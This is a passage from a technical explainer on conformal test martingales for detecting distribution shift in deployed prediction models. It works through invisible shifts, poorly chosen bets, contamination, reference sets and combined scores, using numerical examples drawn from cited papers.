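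If the distribution of scores does not change, the average of any loss that depends only on the score cannot change either. When the score is the absolute error, the squared error is such a loss. When the score s is 1 minus the probability of the true class, the log loss is too, because it equals −log(1 − s). With only two classes, s is also the probability of the wrong class, so it determines both the size of the prediction set and whether the classifier is wrong, which happens when s is above 1/2. The average set size and the accuracy therefore cannot change.

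Other losses depend on information that the score discards. Suppose each minute late costs the courier €3 and each minute early costs €1. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the average cost is about €16 per delivery. If the vans that would have been early are now late by the same number of minutes, the absolute errors keep their distribution, but the average cost rises to about €24.

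A loss can also be a function of one common score but not of another. Squared error is a function of |y − m(x)|, but not of |y − m(x)|/σ(x), which divides the error by the spread expected at that input. Suppose that errors are normal everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes in the city and 30 minutes in the countryside, and that σ(x) equals these values. If all the courier's business moves from the city to the countryside, the second score keeps its distribution and 90% intervals keep their coverage. But the intervals grow from 33 to 99 minutes, and the mean squared error rises from 100 to 900. In Hallberg Szabadváry's simulated move to (20, 10), the prediction intervals kept their average width, but the noise had the same variance at every input.

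### The scores of the wrong labels

With three or more classes, even accuracy can fall while the distribution of nonconformity scores stays the same. The two examples in the following table are not from the literature. In each, the classifier gives every parcel the same three probabilities, but which class gets which probability varies between parcels. The prediction set in the second example contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

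| | True class | Wrong classes | Log loss | Accuracy | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, before | 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.92 | 100% | – |
| First example, after | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.92 | 0% | – |
| Second example, before | 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.51 | 100% | 1 |
| Second example, after | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.51 | 100% | 2 |

In the first example, the classifier goes from always right to always wrong. In the second, the classifier is always right and the prediction sets always contain the true class, but the sets double in size, so they no longer identify which class a parcel belongs to. Every parcel scores 0.6 in the first example and 0.4 in the second, both before and after the change, so the martingale detects neither change.

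The martingale uses only the true label's score for each data point, although the wrong labels' scores also affect which class ranks first and how many labels enter the prediction set. Similarly, the validity of conformal prediction depends on the true label's p-value, whereas several of the quality measures in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* depend only on the wrong labels' p-values. One such measure is the average sum of those p-values.

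An invisible shift can reduce accuracy only by a limited amount, because the class probabilities must sum to one. A true class with a probability above 1/2 always has the highest probability, and one with a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, never does. Between these values, the classifier can be right or wrong. Suppose that a classifier with ten classes gives the true class more than 1/2 in 85% of cases, less than 1/10 in 3%, and something in between in the other 12%. After any invisible shift, its accuracy must lie between 85% and 97%, so if it was 93% before, it can fall by at most eight percentage points. The limit is tight for a classifier that usually gives the true class a very high probability, but almost useless for one that spreads its probabilities widely over a thousand classes.

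### The worst loss that can stay hidden

The same reasoning gives a limit for any loss. Let L(z) be the loss at the data point z, and let M(s) be the highest loss among all possible data points with the score s. Then

worst hidden loss = E₀[ M(A(Z)) ]

The bound is M(s), the highest loss within each level set, averaged over the old distribution of scores. The average loss under an invisible shift can't exceed this bound, because the shift leaves the frequency of each score unchanged and the average loss within a level set is at most M(s). A shift reaches the bound if it moves all the probability in each level set to the worst data point. If some level sets have no worst point, shifts can still come arbitrarily close to the bound. If the loss depends only on the score, M(s) is the loss itself, and no extra loss can be hidden.

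In this example, a classifier reads the addresses on parcels and reports either high or low confidence. The monitor uses only this confidence level as its score. All numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Share of all parcels | Address | Share within this confidence level | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | printed | 90% | 2% |
| High | | handwritten | 10% | 30% |
| Low | 20% | printed | 50% | 10% |
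| Low | | handwritten | 50% | 40% |

The overall error rate is 0.8 · (0.9 · 2% + 0.1 · 30%) + 0.2 · (0.5 · 10% + 0.5 · 40%), or 8.8%. In the worst case, every address is handwritten, but the classifier still reports high confidence for 80% of them. The error rate is then 0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 40% = 32%. The monitor cannot distinguish this from the original situation, or from a switch to printed addresses only, which would lower the error rate to 3.6%.

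The 32% figure assumes that a shift can change how common the four groups are but not the error rates within them. If a shift could also change which parcels appear within each group, both confidence levels could consist entirely of parcels that the classifier misreads, and the worst hidden error rate would be 100%. Dividing the data more finely can raise the worst case but never lower it. The worst case computed from known groups is therefore a loss that could stay hidden, but not necessarily the largest one.

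Complete replacement of one group by another may also be too pessimistic. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, develop a closely related calculation for testing models before deployment. The user names some variables whose distribution must stay fixed and others that may change given the fixed ones. The method then finds the subpopulation of a chosen size with the highest average loss. In one of their examples, doctors order a certain blood test more or less often while the patients stay the same. If the score takes the place of the fixed variables, the result is the worst hidden loss with a cap on how much more frequent any group may become:

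| Largest allowed increase in a group's frequency within its confidence level | Worst hidden error rate |
|---|---|
| none | 8.8% |
| 2 times | 14.1% |
| 5 times | 20.8% |
| 10 times or more | 32.0% |

Printed addresses made up half of the low-confidence parcels, so doubling the share of handwritten addresses there already removes all the printed ones. The rest of the increase comes from the high-confidence parcels, where handwritten addresses are rarer and can become ten times as frequent. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a dataset supports such calculations only for situations it contains. For example, data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events happen that never happen in an emergency department.

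### Alarms without harm

Martingales also raise alarms about shifts that do no damage. Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this with a medical expenditure survey of 33,005 people. They trained a neural network on a third of the data, used another third for calibration, and drew a stream of 3,000 test points from the rest. The score was the absolute error, and the target coverage was 90%. After the first 500 test points, they sampled younger and better-educated people more often. Younger people tend to have fewer and less varied health problems, so the shift should make prediction easier.

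The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals, averaged over 200 repetitions, rose after the change. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, because it also grows when errors become smaller. A second alarm rule, which like CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur, also went off. Prinster and colleagues propose a weighted martingale that estimates how the inputs have changed and reweights the old scores accordingly. It raised no alarm, and the matching intervals became narrower while their coverage stayed on target. Data on bike rentals and superconductors gave similar results.

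In experiments with images, the weighted martingale greatly reduced unnecessary alarms but slightly increased missed ones. On corrupted pictures of handwritten digits, the average number of unnecessary alarms fell from 25.4 to 7.3, while missed alarms rose from 2.4 to 2.9. On mildly corrupted photographs, unnecessary alarms fell from 34.3 to 12.2 and missed alarms rose from 5.9 to 6.6.

Whether the alarm in the medical data was unnecessary depends on the definition of harm. Intervals that cover more than 90% are wider than they need to be, and an operator who learned of the change could have narrowed them. Prinster and colleagues count excess coverage as a violation when they define harmful shifts in an appendix, because it makes prediction sets less informative. By that definition, the standard martingale's alarm was justified. But an operator who wants to know only whether predictions have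 become less safe gets the same alarm whether coverage rises or falls. Betting only on small p-values would have avoided this alarm, because small p-values correspond to the larger errors that make intervals fail.

A more direct solution is to test the loss itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts, and they design sequential tests that raise an alarm only if a chosen loss has increased significantly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as an excessive rise in the model's loss above the level expected under normal conditions. A test of accuracy would detect the shift in the first three-class example above, in which every prediction becomes wrong while the scores stay the same.

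Such tests can be slower than conformal martingales. Prinster and colleagues applied the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the miss rate of prediction sets and simulated a harmful concept shift in the medical data. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, the standard martingale detected the shift after 115 data points on average, and the miss-rate test after 475. The miss-rate test uses only whether each data point falls outside its prediction set, whereas the martingale can also use errors that have grown but still fall inside the interval.

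## How does an invisible shift differ from one that is only hard to detect?

A shift is only hard to detect if it changes the distribution of the scores but the conformal martingale fails to raise an alarm. The operator can then keep the score and improve the rest of the monitor, for example by using different bets or more old data. These changes don't help with an invisible shift, because the distribution of the scores stays the same.

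A formula that Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, use to study betting functions shows where evidence can get lost. Suppose that the next p-value has density q, given the earlier ones, and that the gambler bets with the function f. The logarithm of her wealth then changes on average by

KL(q ‖ uniform) − KL(q ‖ f)

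where KL(q ‖ f) is the KL divergence of q from f. The first term is the evidence that the p-value contains. The second is what she loses because her bet does not match q. After an invisible shift, the first term is zero at every step, so no bet has a positive growth rate. If the scores do change, the first term can be positive but tiny, it can fade with time, or the second term can cancel it.

### A small change in the scores

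Turning scores into ranks loses no evidence if the old score distribution is known. Suppose we replace each new score with the fraction of the old score distribution below it, breaking ties at random. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the divergence of these fractions from the uniform distribution equals the divergence of the new score distribution from the old one. Any loss therefore happens earlier, when the score function reduces each data point to one number.

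This divergence determines how long detection takes. If the average time to a false alarm must be at least γ data points, the monitor of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas detects a change after about

log γ / KL

data points. They prove that no monitor with similar control of early false alarms can be faster to first order. They write the formula with the divergence of the raw data, which is correct for a one-to-one score. With any other score, the scores take the place of the data, and KL is the divergence between their two distributions. The formula is an approximation for large γ and for changes that come after many more than log γ data points. Actual delays are longer, because the monitor also has to learn what the change looks like.

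As an example, let each data point have independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, all normally distributed. The score is the point's position along one fixed direction. A change then moves the mean of the data by a distance of 2, at an angle θ to that direction. The mean of the score moves by 2 cos θ, and the divergence between the score distributions is 2 cos² θ. With γ = 10,000, log γ is about 9.2:

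| Angle θ | Change in the mean score | KL divergence on the scores | Delay in data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 18 |
| 80° | 0.35 | 0.060 | 150 |
| 85° | 0.17 | 0.015 | 610 |
| 89° | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 15,000 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The shift in the data is the same size in every row. Someone who knew both sources and saw the raw data would need about five points to detect it each time. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change in the score, so halving that change makes the delay four times as long.

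Only the shift at exactly 90° is invisible, but the monitor does hardly better on the one at 89°. The detection delay for that shift is longer than the average time to a false alarm, so the monitor would usually raise an alarm by chance before the shift caused one.

Angles close to 90° are normal when data have many dimensions. With 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in a small image, cos² θ averages 1/784 for a shift in a random direction, which corresponds to an angle of 88° and a detection delay of about 3,600 data points. An accidental shift can therefore easily go unnoticed for thousands of observations.

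### A bet on the wrong pattern

Even a large change in the scores produces no alarm if the gambler bets on a different kind of change. Suppose the scores used to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the standard deviation doubles. The gambler knows the old distribution exactly and computes every p-value from it. The scores now spread farther on both sides, so the p-values pile up near 0 and 1. About 52% of them are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% before. The divergence is 0.81 nats, so the best possible bet would take her wealth from 1 to 100 in about six data points.

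The average p-value is still 1/2, so the linear bet 1 + ε(p − 1/2) has an expected factor of exactly 1 for every ε. The probability of an alarm is therefore at most α, just as after an invisible shift. The Simple Jumper uses only such bets. Its active bets lose capital even faster than on a stable stream, because the p-values lie farther from 1/2, which makes the wins and losses larger.

A gambler who bets on both low and high values does much better with the same p-values. Suppose she multiplies her wealth by 2.6 if the p-value is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and by 0.6 otherwise. This bet is fair when nothing has changed, since 0.2 · 2.6 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 1. After the change, her wealth grows by about 29% per data point and reaches 100 after about 18 points.

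Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, tested linear bets and bets on the rank's distance from the middle against three changes in the score distribution. The monitors compared new scores with 1,000 old scores from a standard normal distribution. The new scores followed either a wider normal distribution or one of two symmetric distributions with heavier tails. After 1,000 new scores, three monitors with linear bets had detected almost none of the changes, while a monitor that bet on the rank's distance from the middle had detected almost all of them.

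The gambler can bet without knowing the pattern in advance. Kuang and Xia also split the capital equally between the two kinds of bet. The combined wealth is always at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned, so the split delays an alarm only slightly. Histogram bets, which favour the bins with the most earlier p-values, cover more patterns. Ding and colleagues start every bin with a count of one half, so a p-value in a previously empty bin cannot reduce the gambler's capital to zero.

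Changing the alarm rule does not fix a bet that is insensitive to the shift. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analyse a CUSUM monitor that bets on large p-values when the change makes mid-range ones more common. They prove that if the change comes after about √γ data points, the detection delay grows at least in proportion to √γ, whereas a suitable monitor needs only a constant multiple of log γ data points.

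### Wealth lost before the change

Active bets lose in the long run on a stable stream, so after a change the gambler has to win back these losses before she can reach the alarm threshold.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the gambler bets from the start on the exact change that eventually comes. Before the change, her wealth shrinks by about 4% per data point. Afterwards, no single bet can multiply it by more than 1.58. If the change comes after 10,000 data points, she needs at least about 900 more to recover, even if she wins the maximum every time. Her typical gain is only about 4% per point at first and shrinks as new scores enter the comparison, so she will typically never recover.

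To counter the loss of capital before a change, Liu and colleagues divide the capital among strategies that start at different times. The strategy that starts right after the change has not yet lost any of its share. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas compared monitors with and without such restarts, using the same betting function in both, in simulations where the scores increased by 1.2 standard deviations. The restarts helped more when the change came later, and for the latest changes they shortened the median detection delay by a factor of about 350.

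Liu and colleagues measured the same effect for an earlier monitor without restarts. Its median delay was 24 data points when the scores rose by one standard deviation at the beginning, and 216 when the same change came after 4,000 stable data points. Their restarting monitor's delay increased by only two to four data points each time the stable period became 2.7 times as long. They also prove that keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α forces the worst delay to grow at least logarithmically with the length of the stable period, even for a monitor that knows both distributions.

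### New scores among the old ones

After a change, a standard conformal martingale adds scores from the new source to its comparison set, so later scores look less and less unusual. This effect is called *contamination*.

Suppose a change raises the scores by one standard deviation after the first 100. The p-values of new scores average about 0.24 at first, 0.37 once 100 new scores have joined the comparison set, and 0.47 once 900 have. With n old scores and k new ones in the set, the average's distance from 1/2 is n/(n + k) times its initial distance.

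For small changes, the evidence in a p-value is roughly proportional to the square of this distance. Adding it up over m new scores gives about as much evidence as

nm / (n + m)

new scores would give without contamination. With 100 old scores, 900 new ones are worth only 90, and an endless stream is worth 100. Ding and colleagues find the same quantity in a bound on how often the best possible gambler misses a change. They also point out that restarting the bets does not remove contamination, because the ranks still come from the mixed comparison set.

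Gradual changes are the hardest to detect because the comparison set can change along with them. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classification task in which one class slowly became more common. Conformal martingales consistently detected the change when the class's share rose from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 percentage points, but often missed it when the share rose by 35 points in steps of 5. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that the wealth can start to fall again once the monitor has adapted to the new distribution.

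Part of this limit applies to every method. A long stream reveals the new distribution exactly, but it adds nothing to what the n old scores reveal about the old one. Kuang and Xia turn this into a ceiling for all tests that limit false alarms to α whatever the old distribution is. If normally distributed scores shift by μ standard deviations, the probability of ever detecting the shift is at most

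Φ( √n · |μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − α) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 100 old scores and α = 5%, no such test can detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations with a probability above 26%, however long it runs. With 2,000 old scores, the ceiling is 99.8%. For an invisible shift, the ceiling stays at α no matter how many old scores there are.

### No earlier data

With n = 0, the same ceiling is exactly α. This case is a *cold start*, in which the monitor begins after the change and has no old scores. All the data in its stream come from one source, so a correctly working monitor produces uniform p-values.

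Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this in 2022 with a two-class classifier. One class made up 25% of the source data but 75% of the monitored stream, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In 50 runs with a cold start, the martingales did not grow. In 50 runs with a warm start, where the martingales first received 100 data points from the source, some detected the change but many did not.

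The choice of score probably made these results worse. The score was the sum of the predicted probabilities of all classes that were no more likely than the true class, so every correctly classified data point scored 1. A change from 25% to 75% in one class could therefore show up only in the scores of misclassified points. The experiments also used a comparison set that grows with the stream and a simple mixture of bets. The experiments are good evidence that a monitor needs old data, but they do not measure how well current monitors use it. Operators can usually avoid a cold start by placing scores from held-out training data at the beginning of the stream.

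### A fixed reference set

Several methods from 2026 deal with contamination by comparing new scores only with a fixed set of n old ones. But a gambler who treats the resulting p-values as independent and uniform can win even when the distribution has not changed. If the reference scores happen to be slightly too low, all later scores look too high, and she can bet on this error forever.

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, solve this by charging for the possible error. Let p̂ be the share of reference scores at or below the new score. By a classical inequality, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, all these shares differ from the true ones by at most

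ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

This is the width of the *error band* around the estimated distribution. Apart from a scaling constant, each bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + η(p̂ − 1/2) − |η| ε

where η is the size and direction of the bet. Liu and colleagues compare the last term to a tax, since the gambler pays it whether she wins or loses. She has an expected gain only if the average of p̂ differs from 1/2 by more than ε. For normally distributed scores whose mean changes, and with δ = 0.05, the smallest change that she can exploit is as follows:

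| Reference scores | Error band | Smallest usable change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.05 |

Below this limit, no bet has an expected gain, so the probability of an alarm is at most α even in an endless stream. With 2,000 reference scores, this monitor therefore cannot detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations, although the ceiling for other methods is 99.8%. It can detect the change with the same score if the operator collects more reference data.

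When the change is well above the limit, the fixed reference set helps because the evidence does not weaken over time. Shaer and colleagues tested this on corrupted photographs, using the entropy of a classifier's predictions as the score. Their monitor detected the change faster than a standard conformal martingale when it had 500 or more reference images, but not when it had 100.

Kuang and Xia object that the false-alarm guarantee holds only for reference sets within the error band, so the overall probability of a false alarm may be as high as α + (1 − α)δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, as in the simulations of Shaer and colleagues, this is 14.5%. Ties cause a more serious problem. If scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability, p̂ is about 0.5 for a score of 0 and exactly 1 for a score of 1. Its average is 0.75, far outside the band, although nothing has changed. In 5,000 such simulated streams,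 the monitor raised a false alarm every time. This matters for scores with few distinct values, such as those from a single decision tree, unless the user breaks ties at random.

The method of Kuang and Xia needs no error band because it takes the dependence between the ranks into account exactly. The n reference scores leave n + 1 gaps into which a new score can fall, counting the two ends. Without a change, the probability that the t-th new score falls into a particular gap is

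(1 + number of earlier new scores in this gap) / (n + t)

Four reference scores create five gaps, and the first new score has a probability of 1/5 of landing in each. If it lands in the top gap, that gap is probably wide, so the probability that the next score lands there rises to 1/3, and the probability for each of the other gaps falls to 1/6. The gambler bets against these probabilities instead of the uniform distribution, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

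On corrupted images, with 20 clean reference images, a linear bet of this kind reached a detection rate of 80% after 28 images. A standard conformal martingale needed 176, and the monitor with the error band did not reach that rate within 5,000. With 50 reference images, the linear bet needed 20 images, the standard martingale 40, and the monitor with the error band 94.

This method reduces contamination less than one would expect from its fixed reference set, because it updates its predicted probabilities with the new scores. The gambler's expected advantage at the t-th new score is (n + 1)/(n + t) times its initial value. For a standard martingale with the same n old scores, the factor is almost the same, about n/(n + t). The method's greater speed must therefore come largely from something else, probably larger bets. Kuang and Xia allowed its betting coefficient to reach 1, but limited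 the standard martingale's to 1/2.

### Telling the causes apart

An operator who has kept scores from a stable period can compare their histogram with that of recent scores, and can look at the p-values as well as the wealth. The following signs point to the different causes:

| Cause of the quiet | Sign | Cure with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible shift | Old and recent scores have the same distribution in samples of any size, as they would without a shift | None |
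| Small change in the scores | A slight difference between the histograms persists as the samples grow | More data from before and after the change |
| Bet on the wrong pattern | The p-values are clearly not uniform, but the wealth does not grow | Bets on several patterns, or histogram bets |
| Wealth lost before the change | The wealth rises, but from a very low level | Bets that restart at different times |
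| Contamination | The p-values depart from uniformity and then return to it | More old scores, or a fixed reference set |
| Cold start | The p-values are uniform, but the scores differ from those on held-out training data | Old scores at the beginning of the stream |
| Wide error band | The average p-value differs from 1/2 by less than the band | More reference scores, or exact probabilities for the ranks |

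## Can another score, or several, remove the blind spot?

Any score that discards information will miss some shifts. Yet Vovk proves in *Testing randomness* that conformal martingales as a class can detect any departure from exchangeability, at least roughly. The two results are compatible because Vovk's proof uses bets tailored to the departure and a score that discards no information.

### What the whole class can detect

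The theorem covers streams of N data points, each of them 0 or 1, where N is known in advance. Before seeing the data, someone names a set E of such streams, for example all those with most of their ones in the second half. Let P(E) be the highest probability that any exchangeable distribution gives to E. Let C(E) be the smallest starting capital with which some conformal martingale is sure to end with at least 1 if the stream belongs to E. Then

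P(E) ≤ C(E) ≤ N · P(E)

The left inequality holds because the game is fair, and the right one is the new result. If P(E) is one in a million and N is 1,000, some conformal martingale multiplies its capital at least a thousandfold whenever E occurs.

The proof starts with a single stream, such as 0, 0, 1, 1. The score is the data point itself, and the gambler always bets everything on the next value in this stream. If she is right, her wealth is divided by the share of that value among the points so far, including the new one. The four factors are 1, 1, 3 and 2, so her wealth is multiplied by 6, the number of ways to arrange two zeros and two ones. For ten zeros followed by ten ones, the same strategy would multiply her wealth by 184,756. To cover a whole set E, she divides her capital among the strategies for all its streams, which is allowed because they all bet on the same p-values.

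For 0s and 1s, this score is one-to-one, so it has no invisible shifts. The theorem would allow a different score for each E, but the proof uses the same score for every E and changes only the bets. A practical monitor, by contrast, reduces an image or a delivery to one number, and its gambler does not know E.

The guarantee is also crude. If E is improbable for independent draws from one source but not for every exchangeable distribution, the factor N becomes 1.5 · N^1.5. If N = 1,000 and E has a probability of one in a million, the guaranteed gain is then only 21-fold. Vovk calls the accuracy of these bounds "far from meaningful in practice".

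### A different score for every data point

One-to-one scores also exist for more complicated data, such as points with two coordinates. We can replace each coordinate with the share of old data below it, a number between 0 and 1, and write both numbers in binary. Alternating their digits gives a single score, so 0.101 and 0.011 become 0.100111. We can recover both coordinates from the score, so every shift in the data changes the score's distribution.

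Whether a gambler can profit from the change depends on how she bets. Suppose both coordinates are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation changes from 0.5 to −0.5. The first two digits of the score show whether each coordinate is above its median. The coordinates fall on the same side in 2/3 of cases before the change and in 1/3 afterwards. As a result, the share of p-values between 1/3 and 2/3 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. A bet that doubles her wealth for these p-values and halves it for all others is fair before the change, and afterwards it takes her from 1 to 100 in about 20 data points. The Simple Jumper's linear bets gain nothing, because the average p-value is still 1/2.

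With many coordinates, even a histogram bet fails. Suppose there are 20, all independent except the last two, whose correlation changes as before. The first 19 digits of the score behave like fair coin flips before and after the change, and only the 20th reveals it. Each of 524,288 equal p-value intervals therefore has the same probability after the change as before it. A histogram with ten bins shows practically nothing, and ranks cannot distinguish anything finer than those intervals until the comparison set contains more than half a million scores. Listing the two correlated coordinates first would bring the delay back to 20 data points, but the operator would have to know which two they are.

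### The likelihood ratio

If the operator knows which shift to expect, there is a best score for detecting it. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*, prove a conformal version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical theorem that the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two known sources. Suppose the first k of n + 1 independent points come from Q₀ and the rest from Q₁. For a fixed score s, let T(s) be the share of the first n scores that are smaller than the last one, with ties broken at random. If L = q₁/q₀ is the likelihood ratio, then

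E[ T(L) ] ≥ E[ T(s) ] for every score s

A test that rejects when T is large also has the highest power, at the same false-alarm level, when the score is L. The lemma concerns a single p-value, not the wealth of a gambler who bets on a whole stream.

The likelihood ratio can never hide the shift for which it was computed. Its mean under the two sources is

E₀[L] = ∫ (q₁/q₀) q₀ = ∫ q₁ = 1

E₁[L] = ∫ (q₁/q₀) q₁ = E₀[L²] = 1 + Var₀(L)

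The second mean is greater than 1 unless L is constant, which would mean that the sources are the same. In the earlier example with four kinds of delivery, where the absolute error kept its distribution, the mean of L rises from 1 to 2.21. (If the new source produces data that the old one never could, L is infinite there, which is also a visible change.)

L is difficult to use because it depends on the new source. Dandapanthula and Ramdas look for a change in a complete dataset, so they can estimate L from the data on both sides of each possible change point. In one simulation, the mean of 1,000 normally distributed points rose by two standard deviations after the 400th. The 95% confidence set for the time of the change ran from 359 to 435 with the exact ratio, and from 324 to 424 with an estimated one. For images and text, they approximate the ratio with a classifier trained in advance.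 A running monitor has no data from the new source until the change has happened, so its operator must either guess the shift or retrain the score on the stream.

A wrong guess brings the blind spot back. Suppose the old data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and the operator expects the mean to move by a vector μ. Then

log L(z) = μ · z − |μ|²/2

This score ranks data points only by their position along μ, so it cannot be used to detect a shift at right angles to μ, however large. In Hallberg Szabadváry's simulation, the ideal score for detecting the move to (20, 10) ranks the data by the input x alone, so an operator who used it to prepare for that move would miss every pure concept shift.

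Averaging the likelihood ratios for several possible shifts can produce a score that detects none of them. Suppose half of a courier's vans are late, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 70% or a fall to 30%. The likelihood ratios for these two shifts are 1.4 and 0.6 for a late van, and 0.6 and 1.4 for a van on time. The average is 1 in both cases, so the combined score is constant and cannot detect either change, although each ratio alone would detect both.

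### Combining several scores

Hallberg Szabadváry suggests a combined score that detects the move to (20, 10). It is a weighted average of the old conditional density and a score based on the Mahalanobis distance from the old centre. The distance grows when the inputs move away from that centre, which the density does not reflect. Hallberg Szabadváry warns that the combined score may still miss other changes.

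The courier's traffic lights are an example of such a change. Vans going north became late and vans going south became early, while the errors kept their sizes. If x is centred at 0 and e is the error of the forecast, the squared Mahalanobis distance is x²/σ_X² + e²/v and the density depends only on |e|, so every combination of the two scores is a function of |x| and |e|. The traffic lights leave |x| and |e| unchanged and alter only whether the sign of the error matches the sign of x. The shift would therefore go undetected with any choice of weights, or with a separate monitor for each score.

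Separate monitors avoid the cancellation possible inside a single combined score, but their false-alarm probabilities add up. Hallberg Szabadváry mentions the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed level α equally among the monitors, and notes that the stricter thresholds make subtle changes harder to detect. With α = 1%, each of two monitors raises an alarm at a wealth of 200 instead of 100, and each of ten at 1,000. For martingales, the added delay is modest, because wealth that grows at a constant percentage rate takes only 50% longer to reach 1,000 than to reach 100.

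Averaging the monitors' wealth and keeping the threshold at 100 is valid at a single time chosen in advance. When nothing has changed, each monitor's expected wealth at that time is 1, so the expected average is also 1. More generally, Vovk (2025) points out in *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness* that the average of e-variables is again an e-variable. An e-variable is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed.

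A user who watches the average continuously does not have this guarantee. Suppose delivery times are independent and uniform between 0 and 60 minutes. One monitor ranks the times, and another ranks their distances from 30 minutes. If the longer of the first two deliveries is also farther from 30 minutes, the two times add up to more than an hour. Both deliveries then tend to be long, so the third is the shortest of the three with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. A user needs the ranks from both monitors to infer this.

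Suppose the monitor of delivery times places its first bet on the third delivery, with ε = 1. On average, the bet multiplies its wealth by 1.11 in the case just described and by 0.89 otherwise. Someone who watches both monitors and allows the bet only in the favourable case has an expected wealth of 1.06, even though the distribution has not changed.

*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) treats this problem in general. A *filtration* is the information available at each time. A test that is safe when users decide to stop based only on its own history may be unsafe when they base that decision on more information. The paper cites an observation by Vovk and colleagues that even the average of several runs of the same conformal martingale may not be a martingale, because each run breaks ties with its own random numbers. It shows how to convert the evidence from each monitor so that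 the combination is valid at any time. Without this conversion, the Bonferroni correction is the safe choice for different scores. Different bets on the same p-values can be averaged without either method, as in the Simple Jumper.

### Changes that no single monitor can detect

Two monitors that each track one coordinate cannot detect the change in correlation from 0.5 to −0.5. Each coordinate is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 before and after the change, so the p-values within each stream remain independent and uniform. Averaging the two results or correcting for multiple testing does not help, because neither monitor provides evidence of the change. The two scores together determine the data point, but the change affects only the relation between them, which neither monitor tests.

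Hallberg Szabadváry therefore considers testing the p-values jointly. This is difficult because a stable source fixes the distribution of each p-value but not the relation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the two p-values of a data point fall on the same side of 1/2 in about two thirds of cases. Another stable source would give a different share, so a bet on "the same side" cannot be fair for all sources. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves such tests to future research and points to Boström's (2025) work on testing several sequences of p-values.

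In this example, a third score, the product xy, solves the problem. The log-likelihood ratio is −(4/3) · xy, so ranking data points by xy keeps all the evidence. A gambler making the best possible bets would need about seven data points to reach a wealth of 100. Here, too, the operator has to think of the relation before it changes.

Even a perfect joint test would miss some shifts if different data points can have the same value on every score. Continuous scores can prevent this only if there are at least as many scores as dimensions in the data.

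### Comparing only within a class

Some shifts become visible with the same score if the monitor changes the comparison. In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk introduces *label-conditional* martingales, which rank each new score only among the scores of points with the same label:

pₙ = ( #{i : yᵢ = yₙ, sᵢ > sₙ} + θₙ · #{i : yᵢ = yₙ, sᵢ = sₙ} ) / #{i : yᵢ = yₙ}

Here i runs from 1 to n. These p-values are independent and uniform as long as shuffling the points within each class does not change the distribution of the data. The order of the labels can follow any pattern. Vovk's example is a handwritten letter in English, where "u" almost always follows "q", but the instances of "a" may still be exchangeable.

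A label-conditional martingale detects the lighting change at the courier's depot, which swapped the score distributions of medicine and groceries. A gambler who chooses a separate bet for each class can reach a wealth of 100 after about 19 parcels. If she uses the same bet for both classes, she needs about 63, because small p-values from medicine partly offset large ones from groceries.

By design, this martingale does not detect changes in how common the classes are. To detect those, Vovk adds a second martingale whose score depends only on the label. Multiplying the two martingales' wealth gives a valid test of exchangeability, provided the martingales use independent random numbers to break ties. This avoids the usual difficulties with combining monitors because the label-only p-value becomes known with the label, and the other p-value is still uniform at that point.

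On the scanned digits from Vovk's earlier work, the label-conditional martingale reached about 10¹⁰, compared with more than 10¹⁸ for the ordinary one. The label-only martingale reached a higher value than the ordinary one, so a change in the frequency of the digits was enough to explain the evidence. With a different score for each factor, the product reached 5 · 10⁴³. Vovk used the same random seed for both factors, which breaks the independence condition, but reports that the results depend little on the seed.

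Vovk notes that any feature with finitely many values can replace the label. If the courier groups deliveries by direction and ranks their signed errors, the best bets would detect the change in traffic lights after about seven deliveries.

Grouping cannot help if the score stays the same within every group. In the earlier example, a three-class classifier went from always right to always wrong, but every parcel kept the same score, so the label-conditional p-values stayed uniform too. Finer grouping also leaves fewer old scores in each group, which makes small changes harder to detect.

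### One monitor for errors and one for inputs

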